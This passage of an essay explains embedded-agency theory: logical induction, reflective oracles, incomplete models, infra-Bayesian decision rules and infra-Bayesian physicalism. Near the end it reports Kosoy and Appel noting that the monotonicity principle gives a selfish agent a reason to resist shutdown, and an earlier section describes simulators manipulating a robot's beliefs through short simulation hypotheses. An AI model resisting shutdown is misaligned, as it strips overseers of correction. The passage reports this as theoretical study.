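An agent that plans to spend the night on a calculation can therefore rely on the conclusion it will reach in the morning. The second theorem needs a gradual cut-off rather than a sharp one. Suppose φₙ is the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes this price will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φₙ is false, so it shouldn't defer to its future self. If it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5. The inductor trusts its future beliefs in ordinary cases but can still recognize that they will be wrong about a paradox.

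### Calibration with late feedback

Logical induction resembles earlier work on forecasting. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster described a forecaster that uses no randomness and is *weakly calibrated* on every possible sequence of outcomes. Weak calibration is the gradually weighted kind that Kusum proved for the reflective predictor. Kakade and Foster also choose each forecast as a fixed point, and their forecaster is computable. In Oakes's contrary weather, its forecasts would cluster around 50%, much like the price of the paradoxical sentence.

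Kakade and Foster's forecaster learns each outcome before it makes the next forecast. A logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to billions of sentences before it learns whether the first was true, so its calibration is less reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a group are all true if a certain very distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A forecaster that can't compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. But each new group makes up at least 90% of all the sentences so far, so when it ends, at least 90% of them have been true or at least 90% have been false. The forecaster therefore looks badly calibrated at the end of almost every group, even though its forecasts are reasonable.

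For this reason, the general theorem guarantees only that the inductor's average error comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If the average error converges, it converges to zero. A stronger theorem guarantees that it does converge, but requires the sentences to be far enough apart for an efficient program to check each one before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next. So on days spaced far enough apart, the paradoxical sentence is true about half the time.

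### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use. To check one list of prices, it has to consider the possible combinations of truth values for the sentences the traders want to buy or sell. One hundred unrelated sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may have to check a vast number of lists.

A faster algorithm would still not provide a deadline by which its beliefs are reliable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold from 99 cents up to but not including $1, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. The program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever at or below a threshold after its deadline. Such a price would show that the sentence is not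 a theorem, and the check would eventually find one for every non-theorem, because the price of a non-theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem of such axioms, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

A logical inductor also never becomes certain of a general law that it can't prove. It comes to expect that a search of any given length won't find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but it remains uncertain whether the axioms are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof that no computable method can both have beliefs that are coherent in the limit and become certain of every true general law from its examples.

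Finally, a logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. It has no way to concentrate on questions that matter for a decision, so an agent choosing between two bridges can't direct it to work out which is safer. Logical induction also leaves open Soares's question of what would happen if an agent did something that it won't in fact do. In 1993, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof, anything follows from that assumption. Similarly, once an agent has proved that its code will make it turn left, the probability that the inductor assigns to "it turns right" tends to zero, and the theorems don't guarantee sensible beliefs about what would happen if it did. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that an inductor's beliefs are reasonable before it finds the proof, but they haven't proved this.

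### Could an oracle have a time limit?

A resource-bounded version of a reflective oracle would answer questions about other agents quickly, perhaps with small errors. The program by Leike and colleagues that converges to an oracle might seem close to this, because it can check its provisional answers at each stage in finite time. Wyeth and colleagues extend this construction to machines with more than two possible outputs.

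But provisional answers can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, a contrary machine can run the program up to stage k, find the answer about itself, and do the opposite. This takes more than the k steps that the check covers, so the check ends before the machine contradicts the answer. Raising k doesn't help, because a contrary machine can run the program up to the higher stage too.

A deterministic oracle with a time limit could therefore be reliable only about machines that lack the time to compute its answers. Logical induction makes a similar compromise, since the agent spends far more time on its prices than the traders can spend on their strategies. Assuming that the agent has more computing time is reasonable when it predicts simpler systems. The assumption is harder to justify when two equally powerful agents predict each other, a case that reflective oracles handle well.

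### Agents that are always smaller than their world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's limited size instead of its beliefs about itself. It studies agents that should never stop learning because their world is too big for them to learn completely. Researchers usually model this by setting an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computing power. The paper aims to derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

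They define a *universal-local environment* as a world that can run any algorithm and in which the same local rule applies everywhere. Conway's Game of Life is an example, because each cell's next state depends only on the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell further ahead can require knowing a larger region around it. To predict a single cell 100 steps from now, one may need to know the current state of a square of 201 by 201 cells, or 40,401 cells.

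An agent in such a world is a finite set of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. The world's rule computes the agent's actions and the changes to its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the rest of the world can affect the agent's internal state only through the input cells, the agent faces a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which it sees only part of a state that its actions influence. The usual boundary between agent and environment is therefore a special case of embedding. The environment has infinitely many possible states and the agent only finitely many, so the agent is too small for its environment, however large its designers make it.

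Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for these agents, called *interactivity*. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Repeating one action forever scores poorly because it is too simple, as does tossing coins, because the results can't be predicted. The agent has to keep finding new things it can learn to predict, and its capacity limits how well it can do this.

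This definition uses the lengths of shortest programs, which no one can compute in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. They measure how much lower an agent's errors are than those of a copy that stops learning. The agent receives no outside task and creates its own changing stream of experience by changing its behaviour. In these tests, the usual nonlinear deep neural networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add and rescale their inputs, sustained it better, and larger ones did better still.

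The experiments test whether networks can keep learning, not whether they can form accurate beliefs about their own code or future actions. The result that an agent must never stop learning depends on the choice of interactivity as the goal, which directly rewards continued learning. An agent that only has to keep a room at 20 degrees might learn all it needs in a week, even in an infinite world.

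## Can an agent do well when no full description of its world is among its hypotheses?

An agent that is too small to describe its whole world may still be able to describe some of the world's features. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives a method for learning such features even if the agent cannot describe the rest of the world.

The first section covered the case where the true description is in the hypothesis class and the case where it is not. Kosoy's setting lies in between, because the agent has hypotheses that are true but incomplete.

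### Rules that leave most of the world open

In the earlier sequence, every symbol in an even position copies the one before it. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the odd positions. Kosoy represents this rule as the set of all probability distributions under which the copying never fails. The set includes a distribution in which a fair coin decides the odd symbols and one in which they are the binary digits of π. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*.

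A rule can also put limits on probabilities. In Kosoy's example, a noisy sensor shows one of its three possible readings at random 30% of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the state of the world. The corresponding set contains every distribution that gives each reading at least this probability.

Kosoy proves that for any list of such sets, even an infinite one, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to any set on the list that contains the true distribution. If several rules are true, the forecasts converge to satisfying all of them. This holds however complicated the rest of the world is, even if an opponent chooses the odd-numbered symbols after seeing the forecasts.

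The method comes from logical induction, with forecasts as the prices and gamblers in place of traders. Suppose the forecast for the noisy sensor gives the reading 0 a probability of only 0.05. A ticket that pays $1 if the reading is 0 then costs 5 cents, but it is worth at least 10 cents on average, so a gambler who relies on the rule buys it. If the forecasts kept breaking the rule by a clear margin, this gambler's winnings would grow without limit. That cannot happen because, as in logical induction, the prices limit what each gambler can win.

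For this to work, the sets must be *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet is fair according to the forecast but profitable on average under every member.

The theorem gives no time by which the forecasts will be good, and Kosoy doesn't address how much computation they take. Someone also has to choose in advance how far ahead the forecasts should become reliable, whereas a Bayesian who has learned a complete description can forecast arbitrarily far ahead. Kusum's theorem for the reflective predictor bounds the total error, but it covers only rules that put computable limits on the next symbol or on a fixed number of upcoming symbols.

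### Why not guess the rest?

An agent could avoid Knightian uncertainty by averaging over the set, for example by treating the odd symbols as fair coin tosses. When Filan asked what would be lost, Kosoy answered that the agent would be an ordinary Bayesian again, and a wrong guess about the odd symbols could stop it from learning the rule for the even ones.

To see how this can happen, suppose that each odd symbol is a one with probability 1/3, and that the agent has two complete hypotheses:

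- The even symbols always copy, and the odd symbols are fair coin tosses.
- The even symbols copy with probability 0.96, and each odd symbol is a one with probability 1/3.

For each pair of symbols, the first hypothesis loses one bit on the odd symbol and nothing on the even one. The second loses about 0.918 bits on the odd symbol on average and 0.059 bits on the even one, or 0.977 in total. Because the second loses less, the agent favors it in the long run and keeps expecting the copying to fail 4% of the time, although it never does.

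As with the two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin, the agent ends up with whichever hypothesis fits all its observations least badly. Even Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn the copying rule, as an earlier section explained. An incomplete hypothesis can contain only the copying rule, so nothing in the odd positions can count against it.

### Two bets on the rain

A forecaster only has to bring its forecasts close to the set, but an agent also has to act, and different members of the set may favour different actions. In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which the agent chooses the plan whose worst-case expected utility over the set is highest. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel wrote up under the name Diffractor, describes an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who sees the agent's plan and then picks the worst environment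 for it.

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, and must choose between two bets. The first pays $12 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The second pays $3 if it rains and $6 if it stays dry.

- If the chance of rain is p, the first bet is worth 12p dollars on average. Its worst case is p = 0.3, where it is worth $3.60.
- The second bet is worth 6 − 3p dollars. Its worst case is p = 0.6, where it is worth $4.20.

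The agent takes the second bet. A Bayesian who settled on the middle of the range, 0.45, would value the bets at $5.40 and $4.65 and take the first. If the agent can divide its stake, it does better still by putting a fifth on the first bet and the rest on the second, which pays $4.80 whether or not it rains. By its own estimate, a Bayesian never gains from dividing its stake, because the value of the mixture always lies between the values of the two bets.

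The worst-case rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. When sets of this kind represent someone's beliefs, they are called *credal sets*, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

One objection is that the rule makes agents too cautious. If the chance of rain is in fact 0.6, the first bet is worth $7.20, and the agent gives up $3 on average to guard against an adversary who doesn't exist. Kosoy and Appel reply in their introduction that the worst case is only a lower limit, and that an agent without an adversary will do better. That is true, but the agent in this example still earns less on average than it would have from the first bet.

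How cautious the agent is also depends on its other hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can give ordinary weights to several incomplete hypotheses. It takes the worst case within each and then averages the results using those weights. Suppose it gives equal weight to the ranges 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.6. The first bet is now worth the average of $3.60 and $6, which is $4.80, while the second is still worth $4.20, so the agent takes the first bet. It is therefore most cautious where it has no specific hypotheses, which seems to me easier to defend than caution about everything.

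### Why updating a set can break a plan

A Bayesian who updates on new evidence will carry out the plan that looked best beforehand. If an agent simply updates every distribution in its set and then looks for the worst case again, this is no longer guaranteed. Kosoy and Appel's introduction illustrates the problem with a game in which a fair coin is tossed into view and the agent says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

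- In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If it also plans to say "tails" when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "heads" when the coin lands heads, it expects 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" is the better plan because it guarantees an expectation of at least 0.5 in either case.

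Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so naive updating leaves the agent with the same two environments. Saying "heads" gets 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. An extra 0.01 for saying "heads" would make it switch, and switching would reduce its guarantee from 0.5 to 0.255.

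To solve this, the agent keeps track of the reward that each environment would have provided had the coin landed tails. Weighted by the chance of tails, this is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now brings the totals to 1 and 0.25, and saying "tails" brings them to 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails". It can no longer receive the rewards from the tails branch, but they still affect which environment is worse overall.

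Each member of the updated set therefore has two parts. The first is a distribution over what may still happen, multiplied by the probability it gave to what has already happened. The second is a fixed number, the expected reward from the branches that didn't occur. Kosoy and Appel call this pair an *a-measure*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies the fixed number as what distinguishes sets of a-measures from ordinary credal sets. Kosoy told Filan that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule in other terms, and that the new parts were the mathematical form and its combination with theories of learning.

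An agent that could randomize in private would do better in this game. It could guarantee 0.625 by saying "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads. Kosoy and Appel nevertheless consider only agents that make definite choices. A random number generator is part of the world, so it may be biased, missing or readable by others. An agent that uses one should include the device's behavior in its hypotheses. Reflective oracles, by contrast, give every agent random answers that no one can predict.

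### Worlds that predict the agent

An agent cannot simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent. Kosoy therefore regards problems with such predictors as a natural test for a theory that does not assume realizability. In the best-known one, *Newcomb's problem*, the agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that always contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

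Kosoy and Appel represent this as a set of two environments, one for each prediction. They add an artificial rule that gives the agent an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever acts differently from the prediction. Murphy will never choose an environment where that happens. So if the agent plans to take one box, Murphy has to choose the environment with the full box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it plans to take both, Murphy has to choose the one with the empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, without simulating the predictor.

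The infinite-reward version of the trick works only for agents that make definite choices. A second version, which gives the highest ordinary reward forever instead, fits better with theories of learning but covers fewer problems.

### What the guarantees promise

Learning theorists measure an agent's success by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it would have gotten if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. In infra-Bayesianism, the standard of comparison is the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case.

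Suppose an agent can play one of two slot machines in each round. An adversary resets the chances of winning every round, to between 0.3 and 0.6 on the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.5 on the second. The agent has to learn these ranges. Someone who knew them would play the second machine and be sure of winning at least 40% of the time on average. If the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its average winnings eventually reach at least this level. The first machine might pay out 60% of the time, but the agent isn't guaranteed to discover this unless one of its hypotheses includes it.

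Researchers call such problems *robust bandits*. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* compares them with an older setting, smoothed online learning, in which the adversary also has to choose from a credal set. In that setting, the learner knows the set in advance but has to do as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight. A robust bandit learner has to discover the set, but it is held to a worst-case standard that is easier to meet.

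An agent may need to know little about its world, as a class of hypotheses in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) shows. For each stage and situation, a hypothesis in this class recommends one action and gives a minimum for the expected sum of the immediate reward and a rating of the next situation. It doesn't specify what the other actions would do. For example, a robot might have the hypothesis "at this junction, turn left, and reward plus rating will average at least 0.7". This can be true in a world that the robot could never simulate, including one warmed by the robot's own processor. If the ratings are themselves minimums for later rewards, the robot can rely on the whole recommended route.

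No guarantee of this kind can cover every class of hypotheses, because an agent may only be able to find out whether an action is fatal by trying it. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* discusses such traps before defining what an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. Kosoy and Appel now recommend it in place of their own introduction.

In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that how hard it is to compute a good policy depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary agents, and that it was largely unknown which priors are manageable. With a prior like Solomonoff's, the policy is uncomputable. Working agents now exist for small problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements planning with a-measures in a finite setting and reports that its agents do better than classical ones in the worst case. The result confirms that the method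 can work in practice, but since infra-Bayesian agents maximize the worst case and classical ones don't, it doesn't settle whether the worst case is the right thing to maximize.

### Finding oneself in a world described from outside

The agents so far in this section can learn about worlds too large for them, but they still stand outside those worlds and exchange actions and observations with them. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes this boundary. Its answer to the problem of naturalized induction does not use separate bridge hypotheses to connect the physical world to the agent's observations.

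One objection to bridge hypotheses is that they distort an agent's reasoning. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, so that every pixel goes black. If the robot's hypotheses are about its pixels, "the laws of physics change when all my pixels are black" is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, so the robot has to take it seriously. In a description of the world from outside, the camera is a complicated object with no special importance, so a law of physics that mentions it would be very improbable.

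They also worry about deception. Beings in another imaginable universe might simulate the robot and write its observations in a place that is very easy to specify. If this made the hypothesis "I am in their simulation" 100 bits shorter than the true one, the robot would consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely before seeing any evidence. The simulators could then make the robot expect whatever would lead it to act in their favour. Kosoy and Appel think such attacks remain possible against their own agents but would no longer give the false hypothesis this overwhelming advantage.

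A physicalist hypothesis describes both the physical history of the universe, in any terms from tennis balls to quantum fields, and a table that lists an output for every program. No agent can run every program, so the theory represents logical uncertainty as uncertainty about which table is correct. (The table includes an output even for programs that never halt, which does no harm because the agent will never see evidence about those outputs.) A hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over histories and tables, so it can link the two. For the program in the first section that turns left if a certain digit of √2 is 1, the hypothesis would pair tables in which the digit is 1 with histories in which the program turns left.

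### When does a world run a program?

The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the world runs. As Kosoy explained it to Filan, the world runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1.

A toy world might contain one program and one lamp. The agent has no idea what the program outputs, but it believes that the lamp is red with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp is red with probability at least 0.2 and green with probability at least 0.1. In this overlap, which totals 0.3, the lamp need not depend on the program. In the remaining 0.7, the lamp is red if the output is 1 and green if it is 0, so something in the world must have computed the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that under the bridge transform,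 the probability that the world runs the program is always at least one minus the overlap, which is 0.7 here.

With more programs, the transform records which tables are compatible with the physical facts. Suppose there are two programs, A and B, and a screen that shows A's output. Each program can output 0 or 1, so there are four possible tables. If the screen shows 1 and nothing in the world depends on B, the two tables in which A outputs 1 remain. The physical world then contains A's result but not B's. The formal definition requires that replacing the table with any other compatible with the same physical facts produces beliefs that still belong to the original hypothesis.

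This requires Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy explains in the comments on the post that, with an ordinary probability distribution, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. The transform also implies that a program is running whenever the agent is already sure of its output. For example, she writes that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

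An agent locates itself in a world by applying the same test to its own program. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares a world in which its program, given the input "red room", outputs "raise the left hand" with one in which it outputs "raise the right hand". If the two worlds differ physically, something in the world is running the agent's program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the observation.

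The two identical robots in the first section knew everything about their building except whether they were in the room with the red lamp or the green lamp. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the building runs the robots' program on both inputs, and there is no further fact about which robot "I" am. The program only has to determine what to do if it sees red and what to do if it sees green. That is enough for choosing a policy, but it seems to me that it replaces the original question rather than answering it, since the robot still can't say how likely it is to see red.

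The theory doesn't count how many copies of an agent see the same thing because, Kosoy argues, no one can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies, but if a single server calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is unclear whether it is running one copy or two.

### Choosing a policy

In this theory, the agent's goals concern which programs run and what they output, so its preferences don't depend on the terms in which a hypothesis describes physics. This is how the theory deals with Soares's problem of finding diamond in a world-model. An agent that wants diamonds picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and values worlds that run this theory's calculations for histories with plenty of diamond. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that such an agent has to treat a simulated diamond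 as just as good as a real one.

To evaluate a policy, the agent considers the possibilities in which its program behaves as the policy prescribes, and takes the worst expected result among them. Kosoy and Appel add the restriction that the agent takes responsibility only for situations it reached through an unbroken series of its own observations and actions. Without this restriction, the agent would have to take into account that someone could run its program with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn.

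They also propose a score for an agent's source code, the kind of measure Soares had asked for. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent, where simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. An agent scores 10 bits if this probability is 1 in 1,024.

As a check, Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory agrees with ordinary infra-Bayesianism when agent and environment are separate and nothing else in the world simulates the agent. But they have not proved that a physicalist agent learns. Kosoy expects that if an experiment can reveal which hypothesis is true without sacrificing much, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. In a review of the post a year later, she wrote that she had since worked mostly on regret bounds for bandits and had made little progress on physicalism's open problems.

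### Why more computation is never worse

In the lamp example, the bridge transform gave only a lower limit of 0.7 on the probability that the world runs the program. The probability could be as high as 1. A physicalist agent can never be sure that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the world might show that it is. Kosoy gives the example of an unknown structure beneath the quantum fields that encodes suffering people.

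Since the agent assumes the worst, it would be pointless for it to prefer that a program not run, because in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does. The *monotonicity principle* therefore requires that running more programs never makes an outcome worse. Suppose an agent cares only about being in a red room or a green room. Then no outcome can be worse than running its program on neither input, and none can be better than running it on both.

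It follows that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent and that additional copies of the agent can never do harm. In Kosoy and Appel's loss function for such agents, the best-off copy determines the result. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values. People don't seem to think like this, since they can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel also note that the principle gives a selfish agent a reason to resist being shut down.

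They offer four responses, beginning with the one they find most plausible:

1. Humans are not perfect physicalists, and a further theory should describe agents who see themselves as separate in a physical world.
2. Something is wrong with the theory. An easy repair exists, but it would break the rule that a more detailed description only narrows down the agent's beliefs, and they expect that this would make learning harder.
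3. No agent can be certain that death is the end. What looks like a preference for death over suffering may reflect some belief in an afterlife.
4. People should accept the strange consequences.

They argue that an AI system with monotonic preferences might still serve people fairly well. It would make a serious mistake if it had to choose between the end of everything and something even worse, but they write that something else has probably gone terribly wrong by then. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, although it would usually have no reason to. They add that this needs more careful analysis. In her later review, Kosoy called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

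### Does the agent know its own program?

An agent can search the world for its own program only if it knows what that program is. Kosoy answers that a computer program can always obtain its own text by quining, the technique from Kleene's theorem. AIXI cannot do this, because it is uncomputable and so has no finite source code. AIXI also could not discover physicalism by itself, because the hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's infinite code. Kosoy thinks that an agent with access to a computer might discover physicalism if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program.

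Quining works for an agent whose designers gave it a fixed program. But people have never seen their own source code, and damage or an upgrade can change a machine's program while it runs. Bensinger wanted agents to be able to correct their bridge hypotheses for a similar reason. A physicalist agent that is mistaken about its own source code would look for the wrong program and could conclude that it doesn't itself exist in the world it is observing. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the agent's source code among the extensions they have yet to work out.
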